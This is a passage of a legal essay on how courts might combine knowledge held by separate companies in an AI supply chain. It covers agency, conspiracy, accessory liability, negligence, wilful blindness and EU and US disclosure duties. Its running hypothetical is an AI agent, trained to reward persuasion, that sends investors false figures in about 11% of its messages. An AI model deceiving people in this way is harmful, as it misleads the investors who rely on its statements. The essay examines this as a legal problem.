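Most suppliers are not their customers' agents. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) lists three elements of agency: the principal agrees that the agent will act for it, the agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to its control, and the agent either agrees or does the work. The developer of a general-purpose model provides a service to companies that buy access, but it runs its own business on its own terms and serves thousands of customers at once.

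*Mobley v. Workday* tests how far a court will extend those elements to software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform. He got none of them, and the rejections often came within minutes. In February 2023, he sued Workday instead of the employers. Federal employment law covers "any agent" of an employer as well as the employer.

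In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let part of the case continue. Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) reports that she dismissed the claim that Workday was an "employment agency" but accepted that it could be the employers' agent. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday's software a job they traditionally did themselves, rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, leaving claims of disparate impact, which allege that a practice disadvantages one group, regardless of intent.

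O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?* reports that the judge at the hearing seemed troubled by a question about divided knowledge. Suppose a vendor sells an employer a screening tool that the vendor knows excludes graduates of historically Black colleges. The employer doesn't know this, and the vendor isn't the employer. Treating the vendor as an agent solves this problem by making the vendor directly liable.

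But the vendor in that hypothetical already has the whole guilty mind, and agency only gives it the legal status it lacked. That status would not help if the vendor knew one harmless-looking fact and the employer knew another. To combine the two facts, a court would also have to use section 5.03 to charge the employer with what its agent knew, which *Mobley* did not require.

The case is still at an early stage. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, after Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also let claims under California law proceed in June 2026. None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software discriminated.

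Chang supports the agency theory but recognises that control is its weak point, because an employer can't inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise the software as it runs. Chang answers that the employer keeps the *right* to control, because it can end the contract, reconfigure or disable features, audit the results and override a rejection. Some of these powers are too common to establish agency. Almost any business can cancel its electricity contract, but nobody thinks the electricity company is its agent. The stronger part of the argument is that Workday took over a decision the employers used to make.

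That reasoning also limits the theory. Chang accepts that a vendor that supplies a candidate database without scoring or filtering candidates is not an agent. A developer is not an agent either if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define the model, for employers to download and run themselves, because no employer has delegated anything to the developer.

In version two of the investor-messages example, the fine-tuner is the best candidate for the deployer's agent, but it would have to do more than deliver a model. If the deployer hired it to run investor communications and kept the right to override it, the deployer would have notice of B's fact as well as C's and D's. The deployer would still lack notice of A's error rates unless the developer were also its agent, or A told B the rates without requiring B to keep them secret.

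With those changes, the deployer would have notice of all four facts. A US court would still have to choose between the weak and strong readings of collective knowledge. The changes would help an English prosecutor much less, because a supplier's engineer is not the deployer's directing mind and is unlikely to be one of its senior managers.

### Sister companies and joint ventures

The law treats a parent and its subsidiaries as separate persons, even when they share a building and several directors, so belonging to the same corporate group does not by itself allow their knowledge to be combined. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a pollution case, the Supreme Court started from the presumption that a director of both companies is acting for the subsidiary when doing the subsidiary's business. Courts can disregard the separation if an owner abuses it, but they do so sparingly.

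A, B and C would therefore still have different employers even if one parent owned the developer, the fine-tuner and the deployer. The result could change if the parent ran the whole project and the subsidiaries carried it out as its agents. It could also change if one engineer both tested the model and fine-tuned it, because that engineer would know both A's and B's facts and a court would not need to combine different people's knowledge.

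A joint venture can be a better basis than common ownership for attributing one company's knowledge to another. If the venture is a partnership, its members share some knowledge by law. For example, under the UK's Partnership Act 1890, notice about the partnership's affairs to a partner who habitually acts in its business generally counts as notice to the firm. To find that a joint venture exists, American courts typically require an agreement, a common purpose, a shared financial interest and a shared right of control.

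*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* describes fine-tuning as co-creation, which sounds like a common purpose. The other elements are harder to find. A developer that charges a fixed price for access gets paid whether or not its customer's product makes money, and the customer doesn't help decide how the developer trains its next model. In version two, the three companies would have to share the profits from signed agreements and decide together how to train and use the agent, and companies working that closely would probably hold the launch meeting anyway.

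### Sugar, morphine and rent

Conspiracy is an agreement to do something unlawful, and each member has to know enough about the plan to agree to it. Once a prosecutor proves this, US federal courts can hold each member responsible for foreseeable crimes that the others commit to advance the plan. The rule makes members responsible for such acts by others, but it can't combine several people's innocent knowledge into a guilty plan.

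In England, a conspirator generally must intend or know every fact that makes the planned conduct criminal, even if the crime itself requires less, so suspicion was not enough in *Saik*.

Suppliers have often known roughly what their customers were doing. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that people who sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers did not join the distillers' conspiracy merely by knowing about the stills. Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a company that sold morphine by mail to a doctor in South Carolina. The doctor was buying far more than a medical practice could use. The company encouraged large orders with discounts, and continued to do so after the Bureau of Narcotics warned it about its sales methods.

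A model developer that knows some of its customers commit fraud looks like the sugar sellers, but it looks more like Direct Sales if it notices a particular customer producing thousands of fraudulent messages a day and offers that customer a volume discount.

An algorithm can also combine information from companies that never talk to each other. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, discuss the litigation against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. According to the US government's complaint, the landlords gave RealPage private data about leases and occupancy, and the software used it to recommend rents above competitive levels.

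In 2023, a federal court let tenants' claims about apartment buildings proceed, and 27 landlords later agreed to settlements totalling $141.8 million. Besides pointing to pooled data, the tenants had to allege an agreement, and they said the landlords had delegated their pricing decisions to a common decision maker.

In version two, the companies agreed only to supply, train and use a model, which is lawful. For conspiracy, at least two of them would have to agree to deceive investors. An email in which C told B to keep the version of the model that made things up, because it sold better, would be good evidence of that agreement if B agreed. The developer would still not be part of the conspiracy unless somebody there joined it.

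### General awareness of misuse

Aiding and abetting doesn't require an agreement, so it may seem better suited to a developer that knows about misuse and keeps selling. Its limits in US civil law come largely from the Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, alleging that the companies had known for years that ISIS was using their platforms and had failed to remove it. The statute they sued under covers anyone who aids and abets an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance".

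Congress had directed courts to follow *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a burglar killed a man during a break-in. The burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, had kept the books for his stolen-goods business. She was not at the burglary and did not know about the killing, but the court held her liable for the death. Liability under *Halberstam* requires that the person the defendant helped committed a wrongful act, that the defendant was generally aware of having a role in illegal activity, and that the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrongful act.

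The relatives in *Taamneh* had alleged enough to satisfy the general awareness requirement, because the companies knew they were playing some role in what ISIS did. But the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the relatives on the last requirement. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the companies had to have knowingly helped with the actionable wrong, which was the nightclub attack, and that helping ISIS's "enterprise" in general was not enough.

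Tomaszewski notes that the Court treated knowledge and assistance as "working in tandem", so weaker evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other. The companies had given ISIS the same service as everyone else and, once their recommendation algorithms were running, had at most "stood back and watched", as Akerman puts it.

*Taamneh* probably protects a developer that knows only that some unidentified customers use its model for fraud. But the developer's protection may be weaker than Twitter's, because a language model can write the fraudulent message itself, which a claimant would call more substantial help than hosting what ISIS wrote. The Court also left room for liability when a company provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells especially dangerous goods.

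The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) goes further in copyright law. Cox provides internet access to millions of subscribers. It had received more than 160,000 infringement notices, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, and a jury had awarded Sony and other copyright owners $1 billion.

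On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court held that Cox was not liable for its subscribers' infringement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justices Sotomayor and Jackson did not join the majority's reasoning.

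Lower courts had long asked whether a provider knew about infringement and materially contributed to it. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, Ochoa (2026) thinks the majority in *Cox* seemingly rejected that standard. Three weeks before the decision, Mukherjee and Chang had argued that contributory liability would be hard to establish when an AI user's general instruction showed no specific knowledge of infringement. After *Cox*, even specific knowledge would not be enough. The ruling doesn't govern fraud, but a developer sued over its customers' infringement would cite it, since a general-purpose model has many lawful uses.

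### The English accessory

In English criminal law, a person who helps or encourages a crime is an accessory, and a court can convict them of the crime itself. In the leading case, *R v Jogee* (2016), Mohammed Hirsi fatally stabbed Paul Fyfe while Ameen Jogee was nearby, encouraging him. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he had realised that Hirsi might use the knife intending to cause serious harm.

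The UK Supreme Court held that this was wrong and that courts had been making the same mistake for about thirty years. An accessory has to *intend* to assist or encourage the crime and know any existing facts that make it criminal. Foreseeing that someone might commit the crime is evidence of that intention, sometimes strong, but not a substitute for it. A second jury convicted Jogee of manslaughter.

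But a supplier does not have to want the crime to happen. The judges mentioned an arms supplier, who may intend to help a customer commit crimes without having any particular one in mind. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958), a weighbridge clerk told a lorry driver that his load of coal was about four tons over the legal limit. The driver said he would risk it, and the clerk gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court upheld the Coal Board's conviction for aiding and abetting the offence. After *Nattrass*, a prosecutor would have to rely on someone more senior than the clerk, but the case shows that very little help may be enough when the supplier knows exactly what is about to happen.

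The table applies where a customer has already committed the relevant wrong and the person with the knowledge is someone whose state of mind counts as the developer's.

| What the developer knows or does | *Taamneh* | *Cox*, for copyright | *Jogee* |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows that some customers misuse the model | Not liable without more | Not liable | Not guilty without an intention to assist |
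| It knows that one customer is misusing the model and keeps supplying it | Possibly liable, depending on how closely its help relates to the wrong | Not liable on that evidence alone | Possibly guilty, if a jury infers an intention to assist |
| It adapts the model for that misuse | Probably liable | Liable, if it tailored the service to infringement | Probably guilty, if it knows the essential facts |

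Version two of the investor-messages example doesn't satisfy that assumption, because there is no human wrongdoer to help. The deployer's staff don't know that the 9% message is false, and an AI agent can't commit a crime. C would first have to do something wrong, such as learning the 11% rate and recklessly launching the agent anyway. A would then have to know about C's plan and intentionally help with it, perhaps by increasing the number of messages the agent could send. A and C would then both know about the danger, so a theory of divided knowledge would be unnecessary.

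Since *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), investors in the US have also been unable to sue for aiding and abetting under the main federal rule against securities fraud, although regulators can.

### The Taskforce and the squeezed middle

Negligence avoids much of this difficulty because a court can ask what each company should have known and done, without attributing one company's knowledge to another. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a Legal Statement on how English private law would apply to harm from AI.

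The Statement doesn't bind any court. According to LawtechUK, the government-backed initiative behind the Taskforce, the Statement covers only non-deliberate harm. Whittaker, one of the experts the drafters consulted, adds in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it excludes the economic torts, a group of civil wrongs that includes conspiracy.

The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the AI supply chain. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports that a model developer may exclude its liability and make the deployer responsible for testing. English law limits some exclusions, but businesses have wide freedom to agree who bears a risk. That freedom does not always help application developers, which A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes as a "squeezed middle" because they may be liable to customers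 for losses that they can't recover from the company that supplied the model.

A contract between the developer and the deployer can't normally take away a third party's right to sue in negligence. The Taskforce thinks the result of such a claim will depend heavily on the company's position in the chain.

A deployer or other user who is careless with AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a narrow application may be liable too. The Taskforce's example is a tool that helps radiologists read scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The developer is more likely to have taken on a duty if it has issued updates to deal with such risks. A&O Shearman notes that this gives developers a perverse incentive not to issue updates, but thinks fear of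 the harm, and of being found careless, will probably outweigh that incentive.

The developer of a general-purpose model is less exposed to liability, because the model has so many uses that a claimant may struggle to show that the developer should have foreseen a particular one. The Taskforce therefore considers the developer unlikely to owe a duty over unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses.

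Another passage sounds much less favourable to developers. As quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, it is "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm an AI system causes while acting autonomously, unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The two passages are compatible only because the outcome in each depends on foreseeability. Developers that test their models thoroughly will find it harder to argue that a failure was unforeseeable.

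The Taskforce is more cautious about liability for misuse by other people. It compares the developer of a general-purpose model to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some customers will use its knives in violent crimes. The developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger" if it released a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that people could misuse it to cause certain kinds of harm. The Taskforce calls such liability "not impossible" but expects it to be rare. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison with knives, since misuse of a powerful model could do far more widespread damage, and points out that English courts have recently been willing to consider such novel claims.

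Some duties stay with the organisation that uses the system, whatever its supplier did. An NHS trust, for example, could be liable to a patient for a fault in another company's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken every reasonable precaution. It could then seek a contribution from the developer at fault. These duties are the closest English civil law comes to treating the two organisations as one, but they arise in only a few relationships and do not mean that the trust is treated as knowing about the fault.

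Negligence law can also combine several parties' contributions to a harm. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce's final text allows a court to hold a careless party liable if it "materially contributed" to the damage. This rule applies when several careless parties contribute to one harm and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The claimant still has to prove that each defendant was careless, so three reasonable decisions do not add up to negligence.

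Suppose that in version two an investor loses money by relying on the 9% figure. The deployer is the obvious defendant, because its AI agent was writing to investors with its authority and nobody checked the messages. The fine-tuner is harder to sue. It should probably have tested the model's truthfulness, but English courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant assumed responsibility towards the claimant. The fine-tuner might have done that if it had assured investors that the agent was accurate.

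The developer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen someone rewarding the model for persuading people, because A had done exactly that in testing. But the investor would also need to show that the developer owed a duty to people it had never dealt with. The claim would be more likely to succeed if the developer had helped design the investor service and knew that investors would rely on it.

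### Outsourcing and strangers

The best argument for combining knowledge across companies is that the present rule gives companies a reason to outsource. If the single company in version one turned A's and B's departments into independent firms, a court that would have combined their knowledge before the split could no longer do so, even if the employees stayed in place and the agent sent the same messages. The First Circuit worried about companies that compartmentalise knowledge, and splitting a company does that more effectively than separating its departments. In *Manhart* (1978), which Mukherjee and Chang quote, the Supreme Court refused to let employers avoid discrimination law by delegating their programmes to "corporate shells".

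One argument against attributing one company's knowledge to another is that a company can require its own employees to report what they know, but it can't make a supplier do so. Reed and colleagues, in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, object to putting the whole burden on one party because it would then be liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. They also note that the businesses adapting models are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers. A rule that treated these businesses as knowing the developer's test results could punish a ten-person firm for not knowing what a much larger company had refused to tell it. A rule that worked in the other direction would make the developer answer for the private plans of thousands of customers.

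Deciding whom to charge is also difficult in practice. The employer is the obvious defendant in version one, but in version two the pooled knowledge belongs to no particular company. A court would have to attribute all of it either to the deployer, which sent the messages, or to each of the three companies. The second approach would make the developer as guilty as the deployer, even though the developer had no say in whether anyone checked the messages.

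The objection seems stronger in criminal law, where doing business with someone who knew something should not be enough to convict a company of knowing it. It is weaker when the separation between the companies is artificial. If a company sets up a nominally independent tester, controls its work and arranges never to see the results, a court should examine closely whether the tester is its agent. An ordinary purchase is different, unless the buyer suspected the problem and avoided asking, or the law required the seller to disclose it.

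## Deliberate ignorance and duties to pass on information

Most companies in an AI supply chain could learn more than they do. A deployer can request the developer's test results, and a fine-tuner can run its own tests. If a company chooses not to find out, a court may treat it as having known, but only if somebody there already suspected the truth. Lawmakers have begun to require some developers to hand over information without being asked.

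### A fryer with no patent number

The leading US case on wilful blindness is the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). In 1997, the US company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, to supply it with deep fryers. Pentalpha bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. SEB had a US patent, but Pentalpha had bought its sample in Hong Kong, and its president, John Sham, knew that products made for overseas markets don't usually carry US patent markings.

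Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed anyone's patent, but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's fryer. He failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a favourable opinion. SEB later sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam and other retailers to infringe. Liability for inducement requires knowledge that the retailers' sales infringed a patent. There was no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew about the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued Sunbeam.

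By eight votes to one, the Court held that wilful blindness could take the place of knowledge. Wilful blindness requires the defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk", which the Supreme Court thought was too close to recklessness. It upheld the verdict anyway, because it could think of no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

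Justice Kennedy dissented, writing that someone can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false, and that such a person doesn't know it. He also doubted that wilful blindness is always as bad as knowledge. He suggested that a defence lawyer who avoids finding out that a client is lying on the witness stand may be less blameworthy than one who knowingly presents the lie. Kennedy would have let juries treat avoidance as evidence of actual knowledge, as often happens in practice. But almost every federal appeals court already applied wilful blindness to crimes.

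It is unclear whether simply not asking meets the second requirement. The Court criticised the lower court for not requiring "active efforts" to stay ignorant, which suggests that not asking is not enough. But one of the decisions it cited in support, from the Eighth Circuit, treated an intentional failure to investigate as deliberate ignorance. For an AI company, the answer could determine whether never planning a test is treated differently from cancelling a planned one.

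### Nelson's telescope

English lawyers call wilful blindness "blind-eye knowledge", after Admiral Nelson, who supposedly put a telescope to his blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen to avoid seeing a signal to stop fighting. The main authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001). In May 1990, a fire broke out in the engine room of the *Star Sea*, a cargo ship. The master waited about two and a half hours before using the carbon dioxide system, which failed to put the fire out.

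The insurers argued that the owners had turned a blind eye to the master's incompetence and to defective dampers. They lost because the trial judge had not found that anyone whose state of mind counted as the owners' had suspected either problem. In Lord Clyde's view, turning a blind eye to something requires both suspecting it and having a conscious reason not to look into it.

Lord Scott gave a fuller test, which Mr Justice Nugee quoted in the High Court case *Stanford International Bank Ltd v HSBC Bank Plc* (2020). The suspicion must be "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts", and the person must deliberately decide not to confirm facts they have good reason to believe exist. Lord Scott reasoned that if a vague suspicion were enough, courts would be treating gross negligence as knowledge.

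The American test depends on how likely the defendant thought the fact was, while the English test depends on the basis for the suspicion and how specific it was. Someone with solid evidence of a one-in-three chance might satisfy the English test but not the American one. The English test also clearly covers a person who decides not to ask. RK LLP's *Dispute Resolution Case Law Update* (2019) adds that weaker suspicions are "not wholly irrelevant" when a court decides whether someone who helped with another person's wrong was dishonest.

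A recent example is the High Court's *Grosvenor Property Developers Limited (In Liquidation) v Portner Law Limited* (2025). Two directors of a failed student-housing company misappropriated about £2.4 million of its money, which then passed through a law firm's client account. Months before the first payment, another client had emailed Daniel Broughton, the partner involved, that one of the directors was "dodgy". Broughton replied that the director's convoluted proposal made him think something was "not quite right". According to Hailsham Chambers, the judge found that Broughton had repeatedly turned a blind eye to obvious causes for concern and had sometimes been actively dishonest. The firm was vicariously liable for what he did.

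### One person suspects and another doesn't look

Sham and Broughton each had a suspicion and chose not to check it. In a large company, one person can have the suspicion and another can make the choice. Suppose an analyst suspects that a model invents figures, and a product manager who has heard nothing about it turns down an audit to save money. The manager can't have been trying to avoid confirming a suspicion that only the analyst had, but combining the analyst's suspicion with the manager's decision makes it look as if the company suspected a problem and avoided checking.

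A US court that accepted the collective knowledge doctrine could treat the analyst's suspicion as the company's. The court would still need to find a decision to stay ignorant. Such a decision involves purpose, and courts have mostly refused to establish purpose by combining several people's innocent states of mind. The answer changes if the analyst tells the manager, "You won't like what the audit finds," because the manager can become suspicious without seeing any data. One vague remark might not be enough for either test, though.

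*Stanford* is the closest English authority. Robert Allen Stanford's bank in Antigua was a Ponzi scheme, and HSBC had run accounts for it since 2003. The liquidators sued HSBC for dishonestly helping Stanford, claiming about £118 million that HSBC had paid out of the accounts in roughly the six months before they were frozen. They could not identify a dishonest employee, so they argued that HSBC as a whole had been reckless and had a culture of not finding things out.

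Nugee struck out the dishonesty claim. Borrowing from an earlier judge, he said that when someone fails to make an obvious inquiry, the question is "why not?" If it was because nobody suspected anything, however foolish that was, there is no dishonesty. For this purpose, an "innocent" employee is anyone who is not dishonest, including one who is very bad at the job.

On appeal, the liquidators' barrister argued that senior managers had dishonestly run HSBC so that "nobody ever got to the point of realising" what Stanford was doing. The Court of Appeal rejected this too, as Gatehouse Chambers' *Corporate dishonesty* (2021) reports. Sir Geoffrey Vos held that blind-eye knowledge in a company of any size requires at least one person to have been dishonest. A claimant may sometimes start a case without naming that person, if the company's documents are likely to reveal who it was. But the liquidators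 had accepted that they might never find such a person.

Diamantis describes a similar gap in American law. In his example, a gas company's office staff know the safety standards and its field staff know how the pipeline is run, but the two groups don't communicate. A technical fault might have blocked the messages, executives might have thought a better system was too expensive, or an executive might have cut the connection to reduce the company's criminal liability. Diamantis thinks that cutting the connection for this reason is morally equivalent to knowledge, but says that wilful blindness probably doesn't cover it, because the executive kept other people ignorant, not herself.

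*Global-Tech* suggests that this gap is a little narrower than he thinks. Sham kept his lawyer ignorant, which helped Sham stay ignorant too. An executive does much the same if she already thinks a violation is highly probable and stops two teams from sharing findings because the results would reach her. If she acts out of general caution and suspects nothing in particular, neither country's test covers her. The False Claims Act is more flexible, since the court in *SAIC* accepted that a company's structure could be evidence of deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard.

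### Telling a silo from a screen

Knowledge is usually divided within a company for ordinary reasons. Diamantis compares a large company to an assembly line, where a worker who fits the bolts doesn't need to know how to build a car. This division often hurts companies themselves, and he cites an estimate that the Fortune 500 lost $31.5 billion by failing to share knowledge internally. A court should therefore be slow to assume that two teams failed to talk because somebody intended to keep them from sharing information.

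AI companies have some good reasons to limit what their staff know. Evaluators often hide test questions from the engineers who train a model, because a model trained on the questions can score well without being any better. A company may also restrict access to dangerous biological information, or promise customers that its staff won't read their data. But each reason justifies only a particular restriction. The need to protect a test justifies hiding the questions from the engineers, but it doesn't justify hiding the score from the person who decides whether to release the model. Hiding the score might protect that person, but it protects no one else.

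The timing of a confidentiality rule, and any difference in how the company shares good and bad results, would be good evidence of the rule's purpose. A rule that evaluators may share results only with the legal department looks worse if the company introduced it the week after a bad result than if it had been in force for years. If high scores reach the sales team within hours but low scores stay with the evaluators, confidentiality is a poor explanation. Investigators could also ask whether an engineer with a legitimate need could get access, whether anyone refused a harmless summary, and whether similar companies share such results.

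None of this proves wilful blindness by itself, because someone must have suspected the particular problem. A suspicious pattern is useful mainly because it helps to identify that person. Nyquist and colleagues still advise companies to avoid even appearing to take advantage of silos, because prosecutors may see the silos as intentional.

### Who has to tell whom

The EU's AI Act requires some upstream companies to share information whether or not anyone asks. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their AI systems. The documentation must let those companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own obligations under the Act. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission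 has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, technical requirements and the origin of its training data. It doesn't specifically list test results. A provider could argue that the minimum doesn't require it to disclose that a model's error rate rises from 2% to 11% under one kind of training. A customer could reply that nobody can understand the model's limitations without that information. Providers can also protect trade secrets, and most free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

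Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its components. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. This may be more useful than Article 53, because the parties can specify which test results they will exchange. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those for uses such as recruitment until as late as December 2027. In any case, the Act does not list writing promotional messages to investors as a high-risk use.

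A fine-tuner can become the provider of a general-purpose model, with its own duty to inform customers. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that this happens when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the fine-tuner can't find out the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of a fixed threshold, which is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The new provider's duties cover only its modification.

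Very few fine-tuners use anywhere near a third of the computing power used to train the original model. B's training run could change the model's answers to investors while using less than a thousandth. The threshold measures the amount of training, which is easy to count but is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour changed. B's company would therefore have no duty under Article 53 to tell the deployer about the reward.

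Two American state laws require AI developers to report incidents to governments rather than to customers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective from 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred.

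These laws target disasters. California's definition includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. False messages to investors would be very unlikely to qualify. Even when an incident qualifies, the report goes to the state, and a deployer may never see it.

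Both deadlines also start only when the developer finds out, so a developer that never investigates a strange event may never have to report it. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify and respond to such incidents. But the frameworks concern catastrophic risks, so a developer could follow one without measuring how often its model misstates a fund's return.

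### An unread report

Developers often publish a model card, a document describing what a model can do, how they tested it and where it fails. Proof that a customer received one shows that the customer could have learned its contents, but not that anyone there read or understood them. A warning that names a specific problem is much stronger evidence of knowledge. Pentalpha could argue about what it knew before April 1998, but it would have struggled to claim ignorance of the patent after Sunbeam told it about SEB's lawsuit.

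Suppose that in version two of the investor-messages example, the developer sends A's results to the deployer in a long report. C, the only person there who receives it, launches the agent without reading it. What C knew depends on what happened before launch.

| What happened | Actual knowledge of the error rates | Wilful blindness | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report went to C's spam folder | No | No | Probably not |
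| C saw it but was busy, and had no particular suspicion | No | No | Probably |
| A colleague had told C that the tests showed false claims were common, and C left it unopened to avoid confirming this | No | Probably | Yes |
| C read it and launched anyway | Yes | Not needed | Yes |

Even if C had read the report, C would not have known which of the two error rates applied. But even the lower rate, about 100 false messages a month, is enough to make a sensible person check the messages.

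In the second row, a civil court might well find the deployer negligent, but a prosecutor who has to prove knowledge would lose, because an unopened email containing the answer gives the deployer only constructive knowledge. In the third row, the colleague's remark makes C suspect a specific fact, and leaving the report unopened is a decision not to confirm it. An American court might also require a more active step, such as C asking the developer to stop sending results.

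### A declined evaluation

Now suppose the developer sends the deployer, B, nothing, but offers to test the fine-tuned model for truthfulness for free. B declines, perhaps for an innocent reason, such as a contract that forbids sharing the customer's data with the developer. An English tax case suggests that such a reason matters. According to Rhind (2023), the Upper Tribunal considered an inaccuracy deliberate when a taxpayer suspects it but "deliberately and without good reason" chooses not to check before submitting the document.

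If B declines because testing would delay the launch by a week, the reason is worse, but this still isn't deliberate ignorance unless B suspected something. B is most exposed if the developer explains why it is making the offer. Once B hears that rewarding persuasion raised the error rate to 11%, B knows the danger and knows that this model had the same kind of training. An email saying "if we test it, we'll have to tell the client" would then show that B's decision not to test was deliberate.

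Even so, B would be wilfully blind only to the general problem. B could believe it highly probable that the model makes more false claims than before, but not that any particular message is false, because even at the higher rate 89% of messages contain no false claim. Wilful blindness could therefore substitute for knowledge that the service sends false statements, but not for knowledge that the 9% message was false.

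### Would companies test less?

If knowledge brings liability, a company may decide it is safer not to test its model for flaws. Simple arithmetic shows when that decision is correct. Suppose the model has a serious flaw with probability *p*. A test costs *t* and would certainly find the flaw, and fixing it costs *f*. A company that releases a flawed model expects to pay *n* in damages and penalties if it didn't know about the flaw, and a higher amount, *k*, if it did.

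Without a test, the company expects to pay *pn*. If it tests and fixes any flaw, it expects to pay *t* + *pf*. Testing is therefore cheaper only if *n* is greater than *f* + *t*/*p*. With a one-in-five chance of a flaw, a $100,000 test and a $1 million repair, *n* has to exceed $1.5 million.

The penalty for knowing, *k*, doesn't appear in that condition. Raising *k* gives a company that has found a flaw a stronger reason to fix it, but doesn't give anyone a reason to look for flaws. If fixing the flaw costs more than *k*, raising *k* discourages testing, because a company that found the flaw would release the model anyway and pay the higher penalty, so it would do better not to test.

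Companies do have commercial reasons to test for many flaws, since customers don't want a model that fails. Diamantis makes a similar point about audits, which can improve efficiency and profits as well as reveal crimes. But the flaw in the example may be profitable. If false claims win more signed agreements, the deployer's sales figures will not prompt anyone to look for them.

The better response is to attach legal consequences to ignorance too. Negligence law can hold a company liable for failing to test when a reasonable company would have done so, and wilful blindness covers people who strongly suspected a problem but avoided confirming it. Lawmakers can also require testing. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. It doesn't require the same of an ordinary fine-tuner, even though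 the fine-tuner's training caused most of the errors in the example.

Courts and prosecutors could also go easier on companies that look for problems and fix them. US sentencing guidelines already offer lower fines for good compliance programmes, but Diamantis cites Jennifer Arlen's argument that the discount is too small to encourage companies to look for wrongdoing when doing so makes punishment much more likely. A larger discount would help only if it depended on what the company did with the results. A developer that finds the 11% rate should have to warn its customers to get the discount.

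## When an AI agent acts and no person knew of the act

Suppose the developer does warn its customers, and C reads the warning. C then knows that 11% of the agent's messages to investors contain a false claim, but doesn't know that the message giving the fund's return as 9% is one of them, because nobody has read it. With more testing and better communication, one person could know everything the employees know, but that person still wouldn't know what the agent wrote a minute ago.

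When an AI agent writes and sends a message to an investor, there may be nobody who knows what the company told the investor. Companies rarely had this problem with human staff. A salesman who writes a false figure has at least seen it, so somebody knows what the company said, even if nobody realises the figure is wrong.

### Sealed envelopes

11% of the agent's messages contain a false claim, so C should think that any given message C hasn't read probably doesn't contain one. C therefore lacks the belief that English law requires for knowledge, and 11% is far below the "high probability" that can count as knowledge under the Model Penal Code.

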